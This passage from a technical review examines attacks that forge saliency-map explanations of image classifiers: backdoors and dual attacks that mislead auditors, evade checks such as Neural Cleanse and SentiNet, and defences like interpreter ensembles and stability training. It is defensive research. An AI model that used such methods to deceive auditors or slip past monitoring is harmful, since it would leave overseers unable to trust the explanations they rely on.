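|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, birds | frame | 97.7% | 53.7% | 99.8% | 51–54% |
| VGG19, birds | off the object | 95.4% | 82.7% | 81.9% | 60–82% |
| ResNet50, birds | frame | 99.8% | 95.7% | 99.0% | 94–96% |
| ResNet50, birds | off the object | 98.6% | 71.6% | 81.9% | 52–72% |
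| DenseNet121, X-rays | frame | 96.8% | 79.5% | 100.0% | 76–80% |
| DenseNet121, X-rays | off the object | 96.7% | 96.0% | 99.1% | 92–96% |

On pictures without the trigger, at least 90% of each interpreter's maps stayed correct. Accuracy on clean bird photographs fell by about 4 to 6 points for VGG19 and by less than 2 for ResNet50, and performance on X-rays hardly changed. The trigger did affect some classifications. In the worst case, the attacked VGG19 classified 66.2% of filtered photographs correctly, compared with 76.1% for the unattacked model with the same filter.

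Fang and Choromanska also reversed the scheme, so that the model gives correct maps only when the trigger is present. They describe this as a way to reserve explanations for authorised users. A dishonest owner could use it to give in-house developers correct explanations and auditors misleading ones.

Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, extended backdoors to the prediction as well. Their attacker controls training and uses the loss

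$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{CE}(x,y;\theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{dsim}\big(h(x;\theta),\,r_x\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the classification loss, $h(x;\theta)$ is the map from the model with parameters $\theta$, $r_x$ is the map the attacker wants for picture $x$, and $\mathrm{dsim}$ measures the difference between the two. The choice of label $y$ and map $r_x$ for pictures with the trigger determines the attack. Keeping the true label and asking for a new map changes only the explanation. A wrong label with a new map gives a red herring, as in the attack on PIP-Net, and a wrong label with the original map gives "full disguise", which has the same aim as ADV2.

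The trigger for full disguise was a white square with a black border, 4 pixels wide, on the 32-by-32 pictures of CIFAR-10. It produced the attacker's class in at least 99.8% of cases for all three interpreters tested, but this figure does not measure whether the explanation map was also disguised. Clean accuracy was 90.9% to 91.9%, compared with 91.9% for the original model. When training used mean squared error to compare maps, maps of triggered pictures differed from the originals about 1.5 to 1.75 times as much as maps of clean pictures did. The disguise is therefore good but not perfect, and it is unknown how often the attack both produced the attacker's class and disguised the map.

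The malware experiment comes closer to a joint rate. Noppel and colleagues backdoored a detector for Android apps with a trigger of ten rare web addresses, which a malware author can add to an app without affecting how it runs. They used a red herring, a fixed list of the ten features most common in harmless apps, because full disguise would have left an app labelled harmless with a list of malicious features. Every malicious app with the trigger passed as harmless, and on average 99.9% of the ten features shown to the analyst matched the attacker's list. Since one wrong feature lowers an app's match to 90%, roughly 99% of apps must have shown exactly the intended ten, if the average covers the same apps.

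On apps without the trigger, the F1 score fell only from 0.679 to 0.672, but precision fell from 0.659 to 0.574 while recall rose. False alarms therefore grew from 34% to 43% of all alarms, which a buyer who checked only F1 would miss.

These backdoors mostly misled only the interpreter they were trained against. This is one reason to compare several interpreters, although Fang and Choromanska designed their joint backdoor to defeat such comparisons.

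### Checks for triggers and control over a model's origin

Standard backdoor checks look for changed classifications, so they have little to detect when a backdoor changes only the explanation. Neural Cleanse, a widely used check, detected none of the joint backdoors that Fang and Choromanska tested. Fine-pruning removes the neurons least active on clean pictures, since the backdoor may depend on them. When the intended map was the frame, the backdoor kept working until pruning had also damaged the classifier. A third check, which groups pictures by the network's internal activity, usually could not cleanly separate pictures containing the trigger from clean ones.

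SentiNet relies on explanations to find triggers, which makes it vulnerable to full disguise. It uses GradCAM to cut out the region behind a decision, pastes that region onto other pictures and checks whether their labels change too. With an ordinary backdoor, GradCAM's map highlights the trigger, and Noppel and colleagues could tell triggered pictures from clean ones with at least 97% accuracy. With full disguise, the map highlighted the object instead, and accuracy was at most 66.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The attack also evaded Februus, which masks suspected triggers.

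Kadir and colleagues try to disable the backdoor without finding the trigger. Many image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal signals using numbers stored during training, such as averages. Kadir and colleagues found that these stored numbers contribute to the attack. Their defence discards them when the model is in use and instead rescales each signal using statistics from the current batch of images. It requires no retraining.

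On CIFAR-10, this cut the success of red herrings and full disguise from 100% to 10% or less. On traffic signs, it cut success to zero in every case except full disguise with gradient maps, where success remained at 57%. However, low attack success doesn't always mean that the model works again. In one CIFAR-10 case, the model assigned triggered pictures to the attacker's class only 3% of the time, but it classified just 41% of them correctly.

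An attacker who expects this defence could supply a model without batch normalisation. Kadir and colleagues found that such models were just as easy to backdoor, with 100% success. They left the development of a defence for these models to future work.

Since checks on the finished model are unreliable, it matters where the model came from. Heo and colleagues argue that a regulator can't detect the hidden bias without the original model or the training data, which owners rarely disclose. An auditor who can demand the data could train a comparison model. A buyer who can get the original network from another source could run both versions on the same pictures and compare their maps. Comparing the parameters may also help, because Noppel and colleagues found that their backdoors change them more than ordinary backdoors do. A matching checksum proves only that the file is the one the supplier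 released, so it doesn't protect against a malicious supplier.

An auditor with access to the code would detect the Slack attack, because its detector is a separate component in front of two models. They would also have to confirm that the inspected model is the one making the real decisions.

Training the model in-house prevents most of these attacks, even if the data comes from outside. All the attacks on image explanations above require adding a term for the attribution map to the training loss, and someone who supplies only pictures and labels can't do that. In 2024, Noppel and Wressnegger called it an open question whether poisoned data alone could have the same effect. The one approach they mention surrounds each target picture with poisoned ones, which takes a lot of effort for a handful of targets. A dishonest data supplier can still plant an ordinary backdoor that changes the classification,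 but the attribution map will then tend to highlight the trigger.

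## Comparing the explanations of several interpreters

Most of the backdoored models in the last section misled only the interpreter that the attacker had trained them against. Altered inputs may have the same weakness. Suppose an attacker alters the photograph of the dog so that the classifier answers "goldfish" while class activation mapping (CAM) still highlights the dog. If the operator also runs MASK, which blurs parts of the picture to find which ones affect the answer, MASK's map may highlight the lawn instead. Zhang and colleagues proposed comparing interpreters as a defence in the same paper as ADV2. They argue that each interpreter captures a different part of the classifier's behaviour, which is also how they explain the prediction-interpretation gap. An input made to produce a normal map from one interpreter may therefore still produce an abnormal map from another.

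### How well a forged map transfers

To test this, Zhang and colleagues took inputs generated with ADV2 against one interpreter and computed their maps with the other three. The table gives the average $L_1$ distance for ResNet-50 between the maps of the altered and original photographs. The last column is for ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD), which ignores explanations.

| Map compared | Attack on GRAD | Attack on CAM | Attack on MASK | Attack on RTS | PGD |
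|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAD | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| RTS | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.22 |

An attack on CAM leaves CAM's own map only 0.05 from the original, but MASK's map is 0.18 away. Zhang and colleagues conclude that transfer is low, with maps about as poor as those from PGD. That is a fair summary of the twelve off-target figures together (six are lower than PGD's, five are higher and one is equal), but the attacks differ greatly. Inputs prepared against CAM left the maps of all three other interpreters closer to the originals than PGD did, by more than a third for MASK and RTS. Inputs prepared against MASK left all three other maps further away than PGD did, and they moved RTS's map by 0.74, more than three times as far as PGD.

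Abdukhamidov and colleagues report that their edge-based attacks transfer "significantly better" than ADV2. Their results mostly point that way, but the differences are very small. With PGD and ResNet-50, AdvEdge's maps were closer to the originals than ADV2's by an average of 0.007 over the twelve off-target pairs, and by 0.015 at most. The comparison includes no attack that ignores explanations. AdvEdge's transferred maps were no better than PGD's from 2018 for CAM (0.23 to 0.27, against 0.22) and about the same for GRAD, though the 2018 figures come from different photographs. MASK's maps were again more than 0.5 away from the originals, even when MASK was the target.

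Abdukhamidov and colleagues' other argument for transfer is more troubling for a defender. In their sample pictures, transferred maps that differed from the original still highlighted the object. A reviewer who had never seen the original map would have no reason to object to one that highlighted a different part of the same dog. A distance of 0.18 from the original map is therefore not enough for the defence to work. The map also has to look wrong, either by itself or next to the other maps.

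### A detector that reads several maps

Abdukhamidov and colleagues trained a program to make this judgement. It works as follows:

1. Prepare altered photographs against one interpreter, for example GRAD.
2. Compute the maps of each altered photograph with that interpreter and a second one, for example CAM. Repeat with the roles reversed, and compute the same maps for unaltered photographs.
3. Stack the two maps like the colour channels of a picture. One variant adds a third channel, the product of the two maps, which is bright only where both are bright. Another uses the map of a third interpreter.
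4. Pass the stack through VGG-16, a network already trained on photographs, to extract features. Only its replaced input and output layers need training.
5. Classify the features as benign or adversarial with gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

Each experiment used 2,000 benign and 2,000 adversarial samples.

| Interpreters | Accuracy | Accuracy with the product added |
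|---|---|---|
| GRAD, CAM | 89.6% | 89.0% |
| GRAD, MASK | 86.9% | 91.1% |
| CAM, MASK | 86.6% | 89.4% |
| GRAD, RTS | 76.2% | 74.4% |
| CAM, RTS | 71.6% | 71.2% |
| MASK, RTS | 70.1% | 71.4% |
| GRAD, CAM, MASK | 97.5% | – |
| GRAD, CAM, RTS | 86.1% | – |
| GRAD, MASK, RTS | 83.8% | – |
| CAM, MASK, RTS | 84.8% | – |

The best combination works well, but adding interpreters does not always help. Adding RTS to GRAD and CAM lowered accuracy from 89.6% to 86.1%, and adding it to either of the other two pairs also lowered accuracy. A likely reason is that RTS, once trained, does not use the classifier, so an input can fool the classifier without changing RTS's map, leaving no evidence of the attack there for the detector to use. In the same paper, when ADV2 used the pixel-shifting method StAdv against ResNet-50, RTS's maps changed by only 0.02 to 0.07, whichever interpreter the attack targeted.

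The paper has no result for a detector that reads a single map, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy comes from comparing interpreters. It also gives only overall accuracy, which combines missed attacks with false alarms. With equal numbers of benign and adversarial samples, accuracy is

$$\frac{D + (1 - F)}{2}$$

where $D$ is the share of attacks detected and $F$ the share of benign inputs flagged. An accuracy of 97.5% means that $F = D - 0.95$. The detector could catch 95% of attacks with no false alarms, or catch every attack and flag 5% of honest photographs. For GRAD and CAM alone, the false alarm rate could be anywhere from 0 to about 21%.

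### Why most alarms would be false

The false alarm rate matters so much because honest inputs usually far outnumber hostile ones. Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is hostile, and that a detector catches 95% of hostile inputs and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. Of 100,000 photographs, 100 are hostile and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 honest photographs, which is 4,995. The share of alarms that are real is

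$$\frac{95}{95 + 4{,}995} \approx 1.9\%$$

so there are more than 50 false alarms for every real one. A clinic with 50 scans a day would get two or three false alarms daily and a hostile scan about every 20 days. Staff would soon learn to dismiss the alarms. They would also have to check each alarm somehow, and for a well-made dual attack the map they normally look at is the forged one.

Catching more attacks would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. With perfect detection and the same 5% false-alarm rate, 2.0% of alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag only about 1 benign photograph in 1,000. A test on 2,000 benign samples would produce about two false alarms at that rate, too few to measure it well. These figures assume that 1 in 1,000 photographs is an attack. The share of real alarms would be higher for a service under sustained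 attack and probably much lower for most services.

### Interpreters disagree about honest photographs

False alarms are hard to avoid because interpreters often disagree even on unaltered images. If CAM highlights a smooth region covering 20% of an unaltered photograph and GRAD highlights specks covering 2%, all inside CAM's region, their intersection over union (IoU) is only 0.1. A rule requiring an IoU above 0.5 would reject this photograph and most others. Zhang and colleagues named this disagreement as one of the two main obstacles to the defence, along with attackers who adapt to all the interpreters.

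*ExAD* (Vardhan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compares each map with normal maps from the same interpreter for the same predicted class, rather than with maps from other interpreters. If the classifier predicts "goldfish", five small detectors check whether the five maps look like those of real goldfish, and the picture is flagged if any detector rejects a map. This check is stricter than testing whether the map covers the main object. If a picture of a dog is classified as a goldfish, a map that highlights the dog should fail because it doesn't look like the map of a goldfish.

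ExAD flags a picture if any one of its detectors does, so false alarms add up. In one version, each detector could flag at most 0.2% of the normal pictures used for tuning, so five detectors together could flag up to 1%. On separate test pictures, the rate was 0.6% to 0.9%. The other version, which also trains on adversarial examples, flagged 0.9% to 1.1%. Both versions caught at least 98% of attacks by attackers who didn't know about the defence. With a 99% detection rate and a 0.95% false alarm rate, about 9% of alarms in the example above would be real, five times the earlier share.

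These results come from small images of handwritten digits, clothing and the objects in CIFAR-10, and each dataset has ten classes. The defence needs a separate detector for each class and interpreter, so ten classes and five interpreters require 50 detectors. ImageNet's 1,000 classes would require 5,000, and each detector would have far fewer unattacked images to learn from. The maps for unattacked images also vary more in large photographs, where the object can be anywhere, so the false alarm rate might not stay low.

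Averaging the maps is a simpler response to disagreement, and Baniecki and Biecek include it among the defences in their survey. Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, scale each map so that its scores add up to one and then take the mean. Let $E_j$ be the map from interpreter $j$, $\bar E$ the mean of all $J$ maps and $\hat E$ a hypothetical true explanation. Then

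$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_j \lVert E_j - \hat E\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar E - \hat E\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{J}\sum_j \lVert E_j - \bar E\rVert^2$$

The left side is the typical error of a single interpreter. The last term measures how much the interpreters disagree and can't be negative, so the mean map's error is never larger than the typical error, though it can be larger than the best interpreter's. An attack that shifts only one of three maps shifts the mean by a third as much, but one that shifts all three in the same way shifts the mean by the full amount and leaves the disagreement unchanged.

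Averaging the interpreters' maps helps against an explanation-only attack, where the operator wants a stable map. It is less suitable for exposing a dual attack. If two maps still highlight the dog but a third shifts to the lawn, the average still mostly highlights the dog and obscures the shift, which is the only sign of the attack.

### Attackers who target several interpreters at once

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, recommend testing a detector first against a strong attacker who doesn't know about it, and then against one who knows it completely and builds a new loss to fool both the classifier and the detector. The detector from the AdvEdge paper has been tested only against the first kind of attacker. Abdukhamidov and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could optimise against all the interpreters, but they say this would take a lot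 of computation and did not try it.

Such an attacker would minimise

$$-\log f_{c_t}(x) + \sum_k \lambda_k \lVert g_k(x;f) - m_k\rVert_2^2$$

which is ADV2's loss with one map term for each interpreter $g_k$. The expense is modest. Going by the AdvEdge paper's own timings for single interpreters on ResNet-50, a joint attack on GRAD, CAM and MASK would take about four minutes per photograph if the costs simply add up. The harder question is whether a small enough change to the picture can satisfy every term. Nobody seems to have tried this against GRAD, CAM and MASK together, so the 97.5% says little about an attacker who knows the defence.

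Other ensembles have faced adaptive attacks, with results that look better than they are.

Vardhan and colleagues began with inputs that already fooled the classifier, then altered them further so that one interpreter's map matched its map for a genuine image of the wrong class. Of their five interpreters, integrated gradients and a simpler version that uses a single gradient multiply gradients by pixel values. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), guided backpropagation and pattern attribution use special rules to pass a score back through the network. The full ensemble still caught 88.6% to 99.7% of the inputs, depending on which interpreter the attack targeted.

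The results for the individual detectors are less reassuring. An attack on LRP also evaded the guided backpropagation detector, which caught only 17.8% of the inputs. Attacks on either gradient method transferred to the other, while the detectors for the other three interpreters still caught over 85%. The five interpreters therefore behave more like two groups than five independent checks. Attacking one interpreter from each group might defeat most of the ensemble, but Vardhan and colleagues tested only attacks on one interpreter or on all five.

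Vardhan and colleagues tried two ways of attacking all five interpreters at once. When all five had to match a single target map, the detectors in the other group were unaffected. When each interpreter had its own target map, the map loss hardly fell and the computer often ran out of memory. Part of the problem was that each interpreter needed different search settings. They list the lack of a successful joint attack as a limitation. Their failure is some evidence that the attack is difficult, but an attacker with more time and a larger computer might solve these particular problems.

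Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability is a Kind of Safety*, attacked several interpreters together. Their system, X-Ensemble, has one detector for each of four interpreters and a fifth that uses the picture itself. A random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, combines the detectors' outputs and has no gradient for an attacker to follow. When the forest flags a picture, the system adds noise to some of the most important pixels and classifies the picture again.

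To get around the forest, the attack is designed to make the separate detectors label a picture "benign" and the classifier assign it a wrong class chosen by the attacker. It mostly failed, as X-Ensemble still correctly classified 87% to 90% of the attacked clothing pictures, 67% to 71% of those from CIFAR-10 and 72% to 83% of those from a 20-class subset of ImageNet.

There are good reasons to distrust this result. An attacker who knows the defence can ignore that knowledge, so the strongest informed attack must be at least as strong as the uninformed one. Here the informed attacks were no stronger on average. In three of the nine comparisons, X-Ensemble did better against the informed attack. For PGD on CIFAR-10, for example, it scored 67% against the informed attack and 62% against the uninformed one. That suggests the informed attack was poorly optimised. On the two smaller collections,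 the informed attack also left out the LRP detector, because Wang and colleagues could not compute the necessary second derivatives. Vardhan and colleagues later attacked LRP by replacing ReLU with a smooth function during the search, much as ADV2 does for GRAD.

In another of the paper's experiments, attacks targeted one detector at a time, and 26% to 45% of inputs got past the whole ensemble. Only about a tenth of those also fooled the classifier. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that fooling both is very hard, but the inputs targeted the detector, so it isn't surprising that few fooled the classifier.

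Rieger and Hansen gave their attacker exact knowledge of the average of the LRP, guided backpropagation and gradient saliency maps. Across 100 photographs classified by VGG16, the attack moved the average less than it moved any single interpreter's map. The attack was explanation-only, so the result is evidence that averaging makes maps more stable, not that it helps catch misclassified inputs. Rieger and Hansen also found that attacks on guided backpropagation transferred poorly to LRP, whereas Vardhan and colleagues found good transfer within that group. Rieger and Hansen checked how closely the map matched the attacker's target, while Vardhan and colleagues checked whether a detector accepted the map, and a map can miss its target and still look normal.

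Comparing interpreters does not protect against an attacker who can change the model. *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019) notes that attacks on a network's weights carry over to all the interpreters considered, and Fang and Choromanska trained their joint backdoor against three interpreters at once.

An operator can also keep the choice of interpreter secret or, as Rieger and Hansen suggest, pick one at random for each input. This takes less computation than running them all, and the attacker has to guess which one is in use. But the 2018 transfer figures show that some guesses work better than others. If the operator picks each of GRAD, CAM, MASK and RTS equally often, inputs prepared against CAM give an average map distance of 0.11, compared with 0.21 for ordinary PGD and 0.32 for inputs prepared against MASK. An attacker who knows nothing about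 the choice should therefore prepare for CAM, which would still reduce the map distance by almost half compared with PGD.

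## Training models and interpreters to give stable explanations

An operator can train the classifier or the interpreter so that attacks on the explanation fail, whereas comparing interpreters changes neither. Baniecki and Biecek describe an open debate about whether it is more effective to repair the explanation methods or the models.

Research on "robust" explanations pursues two goals that are easy to confuse. The first is stability, which protects against explanation-only attacks. If a small change to the dog photograph leaves the answer as "dog", the map should stay the same. The second is sensitivity, which an operator needs against a dual attack. If a small change turns the answer into "goldfish", the map should change enough for a reviewer to notice.

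Keeping explanations stable can conflict with stopping dual attacks such as ADV2, which change a model's answer while controlling its explanation map. If the map never changed under small changes to the input, it would look the same after the attack had changed the answer, and the attacker would no longer need to control it. A defence that has only been shown to keep maps stable may therefore do nothing against dual attacks, or even help them, unless it also makes the answer hard to change.

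### Training an interpreter to react to attacks

Adversarial interpretation distillation (AID), which Zhang and colleagues proposed alongside ADV2, aims for sensitivity. They applied it to RTS, the interpreter that is itself a trained network. AID alternates the ordinary training of RTS with training on a second loss:

$$\ell_{\text{aid}} = -\lVert g(x) - g(\mathcal{A}(x)) \rVert_1$$

Here $\mathcal{A}(x)$ is the version of picture $x$ that ADV2 produces. Because of the minus sign, the loss falls as the two maps become more different, so the interpreter learns to give an attacked picture a different map from that of the original picture.

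Zhang and colleagues compared the new interpreter with ordinary RTS in two tests on ResNet. They first added random noise at two levels, which made the classifier misclassify 3% and 30% of test pictures. On misclassified pictures, the new interpreter's maps changed much more than those of ordinary RTS. They then used ADV2, which kept the maps close to normal on ordinary RTS but not on the new interpreter. On unaltered pictures, the two interpreters gave almost identical maps.

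This evidence is promising but thin. It covers one interpreter and one classifier, and consists of sample pictures and average map distances, with no joint success rate. The loss also rewards any difference between the maps, whether or not the new map highlights what caused the error. Once trained, RTS doesn't query the classifier, so the new version may only have learned to recognise traces of ADV2 in the picture, and another attack might leave different traces.

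The noise test is evidence against that reading, since random noise is not ADV2. But the samples show only misclassified pictures, with no control group of noisy pictures that the classifier still got right, which made up 97% of the total at the lower noise level. If their maps also change, the interpreter is reacting to noise rather than to errors, and any grainy photograph would look like an attack.

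AID also takes a lot of computation, because it needs a new attack for each training picture. The AdvEdge experiments took 9 seconds per picture for RTS, so one pass through the 250,000 pictures originally used to train RTS would take about 26 days on the same hardware. A shorter attack would reduce this time but would prepare the interpreter for a weaker attacker. Class activation mapping (CAM) and gradient saliency are fixed formulas with nothing to train, so the operator would have to retrain the classifier instead.

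### Holding the maps still to protect the answer

Most later work retrains the classifier and aims for stability. According to Baniecki and Biecek, one of the first such defences added a penalty to training whenever an attack could change the model's integrated gradients. Boopathy and colleagues extended the idea in 2020 with a measure that involves two classes. Abdukhamidov and colleagues, who tested it in the AdvEdge paper, write it as

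$$D(x,\hat x) = \tfrac12\Big(\lVert g_y(x) - g_y(\hat x)\rVert_1 + \lVert g_{t}(x) - g_{t}(\hat x)\rVert_1\Big)$$

where $\hat x$ is the altered picture, $g_y$ the map for the true class and $g_t$ the map for the attacker's class. It compares the "dog" map before the attack with the "dog" map after it, and does the same for "goldfish".

This closes a loophole in completeness, the rule that a map's values add up to the output they explain: a map can obey the rule without changing when the interpreter switches from explaining "dog" to explaining "goldfish". Comparing each class with itself removes the switch. Suppose that the values in each map add up to that class's score $z$, apart from a constant. To change the answer, the attack must close the gap between the two scores, so the fall in the dog score plus the rise in the goldfish score must be at least $z_y(x) - z_t(x)$. A map's total absolute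 change can't be smaller than the change in its sum, and therefore

$$D(x,\hat x) \;\ge\; \tfrac12\big(z_y(x) - z_t(x)\big)$$

If the dog score is 12 and the goldfish score is 4, any successful attack must produce a $D$ of at least 4.

The training method turns this around. It chooses the network's parameters $\theta$ to solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,f_{\text{train}}(\theta;x,y) + \gamma\, D_{\text{worst}}(x,\hat x)\,\big]$$

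where $f_{\text{train}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $D_{\text{worst}}$ is the largest $D$ that an attack can cause within the perturbation budget, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the penalty. In each round, an inner search looks for the altered picture that disturbs the maps most, and training then adjusts the network so that even this picture disturbs them less. If $D_{\text{worst}}$ falls below 4 in the example, no attack within the budget can turn "dog" into "goldfish". Stable maps thus become a way of protecting the answer. The catch is that the inner search only finds the worst picture it can, so a better search might find one that still works.

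Training also helps if an attack does succeed. The reviewer then sees the goldfish map, which training has made hard to shift from its position on the unaltered photograph, so an attacker would have more trouble making it look like the dog map. This helps only if the two maps looked different on the unaltered photograph, and I know of no test of this benefit.

Abdukhamidov and colleagues trained a Wide-ResNet classifier with CAM on the small CIFAR-10 images and attacked it at several perturbation sizes. They report that it resisted changes to both its labels and its maps much better than a normally trained model. They compared maps by Kendall's tau, which is the share of pixel pairs ranked in the same order in both maps minus the share ranked in reverse order. A high value is desirable when the label is unchanged, but when the label has changed, it means that the reviewer sees a normal map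 next to a wrong answer. Averages over all attacked images can't distinguish these cases, but a joint success rate would.

Later variants penalise instability in other ways. One limits the curvature of the network's output, which makes gradient maps jump, according to the geometric account. Another compares only the directions of two gradients, ignoring their lengths, because software rescales heatmaps anyway. Baniecki and Biecek also describe a smoothing method that made it harder for an attack on one gradient-based interpreter to carry over to others. This is good for stability and also helps a defender who compares interpreters, because a forged map that doesn't transfer is easier to spot.

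### Ordinary adversarial training

The standard defence for classifiers ignores the maps completely. Adversarial training shows the network attacked pictures with their correct labels:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner step finds the change $\delta$ that does the most damage within the budget, and the outer step trains the network to classify the picture correctly despite it. If this training worked perfectly, a dual attack would fail to meet its first condition and the map would hardly matter.

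Abdukhamidov and colleagues tested AdvEdge against models trained on adversarial examples. They made these examples with projected gradient descent (PGD) at 50, 100 and 150 iterations, which tripled the size of the adversarial training set.

| Attack framework | Success on ImageNet pictures | Success on CIFAR pictures |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 42.5% | 55.0% |
| C&W | 50.1% | 55.7% |
| StAdv | 33.3% | 31.9% |

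Without the defence, AdvEdge succeeded in 94% to 100% of cases on ImageNet-style photographs. Adversarial training therefore prevented roughly half to two thirds of the misclassifications, but an attacker with a few photographs to choose from would still succeed with one of them. The C&W attack may do best on ImageNet because it doesn't limit the change to each pixel, whereas the training examples had such a limit.

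These are misclassification rates, so they don't show how many of the successful attack images also kept a normal map. The defence could probably also be made stronger. Adversarial training usually generates new attacks as the network changes, so that the network can't just learn to handle old ones, but the description of an enlarged training set suggests that this experiment used a fixed set of examples.

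### Teaching the model where to look

A perfectly stable map can still highlight the wrong region. The map for the classifier that recognised horses by a photographer's watermark might highlight the watermark under every attack, and it would then score perfectly on a stability test. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this objection to earlier stability training in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*. They try to fix the problem with a method called EGAT, which adds three terms to the ordinary classification loss.

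The adversarial term compares each training picture with a version attacked by PGD:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\Vert\, f(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \lambda_4\,\lVert \Phi(x) - \Phi(x_{\text{adv}})\rVert_2$$

The first part penalises differences between the two sets of class probabilities, and the second penalises differences between the two GradCAM maps, written $\Phi$. A guidance term pulls each map towards a guide $M(x)$, which marks the parts of the picture the model should use. The last term blends pairs of pictures of the same class and trains the model to classify the blend correctly, with a matching blend of the maps.

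Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on eight collections of photographs, four of everyday objects and four from wildlife cameras at different locations. The table gives accuracy on photographs attacked with 10 steps of PGD. "Best rival" is the highest score among six other training methods.

| Collection | Ordinary training | Best rival | EGAT without guide | EGAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 38.5% | 77.4% | 97.3% | 98.2% |
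| LabelMe | 4.2% | 7.3% | 55.7% | 55.7% |
| SUN09 | 7.0% | 12.4% | 55.2% | 52.2% |
| VOC2007 | 13.0% | 15.6% | 47.6% | 45.2% |
| Camera 38 | 9.8% | 41.9% | 54.3% | 54.5% |
| Camera 43 | 16.4% | 18.4% | 49.6% | 48.3% |
| Camera 46 | 3.6% | 3.8% | 42.8% | 42.4% |
| Camera 100 | 12.1% | 24.0% | 62.4% | 55.3% |

The gains over ordinary training are large, and accuracy on unattacked pictures barely falls. The guide contributes little to these gains. Averaged over the eight collections, accuracy under attack is 58.1% without the guide and 56.5% with it. Most of the improvement comes from the adversarial term. No experiment removes only the part that compares maps, so it isn't clear whether keeping the maps stable helps beyond keeping the probabilities stable.

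Chen and colleagues argue that the guide is worth using because it improves explanations. They test this by deleting the region that the map highlights, which should sharply reduce the model's confidence, and by keeping only that region, which should preserve it. The guide improves results on four of the eight collections in the deletion test and on two in the other test, and worsens them on the rest.

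The choice of guide may explain this. To avoid paying people to mark the important regions, EGAT uses a black-and-white copy of the photograph as the guide and treats the brightest areas as the most important. This works for a white dog on a dark lawn, but with a black dog in snow it teaches the model to look at the snow. Guides marked by people did better. They raised accuracy from 46.6% to 56.8% on VOC2007, a set of photographs from a different source than the training pictures.

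The attacks in these tests tried only to change the class, so we don't know how often a dual attack would beat EGAT. Their main budget was also smaller, at 0.02, or about 5 of the 255 brightness steps, compared with 8 for ADV2 and AdViT. With budgets of up to 0.04, EGAT's accuracy under PGD on the wildlife photographs fell to between 10% and 20%.

Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, use explanations to decide what the model should ignore. LIME scores the features of each training picture. The method labels a feature "spurious" if it meets any of these conditions:

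- LIME scores it highly, but a reference classifier, a well-trained ResNet-50, doesn't support that score.
- A small change to it has a large effect on the output, again without support from the reference.
- Its LIME score varies a lot when the picture changes slightly.

Training then blanks out the spurious features, penalises the network's gradient at them and adds images attacked with FGSM, a one-step method related to PGD. The method then recomputes the LIME scores and repeats the cycle until the results stop changing.

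This refinement raised ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44.1% to 71.4% under PGD at a budget of 0.01, and from 22.0% to 50.1% under FGSM at 0.03. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, accuracy under PGD at 0.01 rose from 23.1% to 42.0%. The comparison is with the model before refinement, so it doesn't separate the contribution of LIME from that of training on attacked pictures, which would raise these numbers by itself. Wang and colleagues report no measurements of how stable the maps became.

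Another of their results looks too good. On CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with added noise, blur and weather effects, the refined model was 84.8% accurate under PGD at 0.01, 13 points higher than on the clean images. Corrupted images are normally harder to classify, so the two tests probably used differently trained models.

The paper also offers a theoretical lower bound on the change an attacker needs, but the bound leaves out the spurious features once the network's gradient at each of them is small. Many small effects can add up. A CIFAR picture has 3,072 colour values, and if the score's gradient is only 0.01 at each of them, an attacker who moves every value by 0.031 shifts the score by

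$$3{,}072 \times 0.01 \times 0.031 \approx 0.95$$

which may be enough to change a close decision. Relying on a reference model has a more ordinary weakness: if ResNet-50 learned the watermark too, the method will treat the watermark as legitimate.

### Stability from a higher learning rate

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) shows that training with a high learning rate (the size of the steps taken in training) can make a model's gradient maps more stable without an extra loss term.

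A one-parameter example shows why this might work. Suppose the loss near its minimum is $\tfrac12 a\theta^2$, where $a$ is the curvature. Each training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $\theta$ to $(1-\eta a)\theta$, which moves closer to the minimum only if $a < 2/\eta$. With $\eta = 0.01$, training can settle only in minima with a curvature below 200. Raising $\eta$ to 0.1 lowers that limit to 20, so larger steps steer training towards flatter minima.

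That is flatness with respect to the network's parameters, while a gradient map depends on flatness with respect to the input image. The two are related because a layer multiplies its weights by its inputs, so a small change in either has a similar effect. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a higher learning rate leads on average to lower curvature with respect to the input, up to a constant factor. These conditions are fairly idealised. Training must be stable and close to its end, the loss must be smooth, and a ratio that compares the network's signals with its weights and gradients must not fall as the learning rate rises.

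They tested this on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, against methods designed to increase flatness directly. Their sensitivity score comes from an explanation-only attack that turns the gradient map as far as it can while a penalty discourages changes in the output. A score of 0 means the map didn't turn. If the output stays the same, a score of 0.61 corresponds to a turn of about 36 degrees and 0.10 to about 6 degrees.

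| Training method | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
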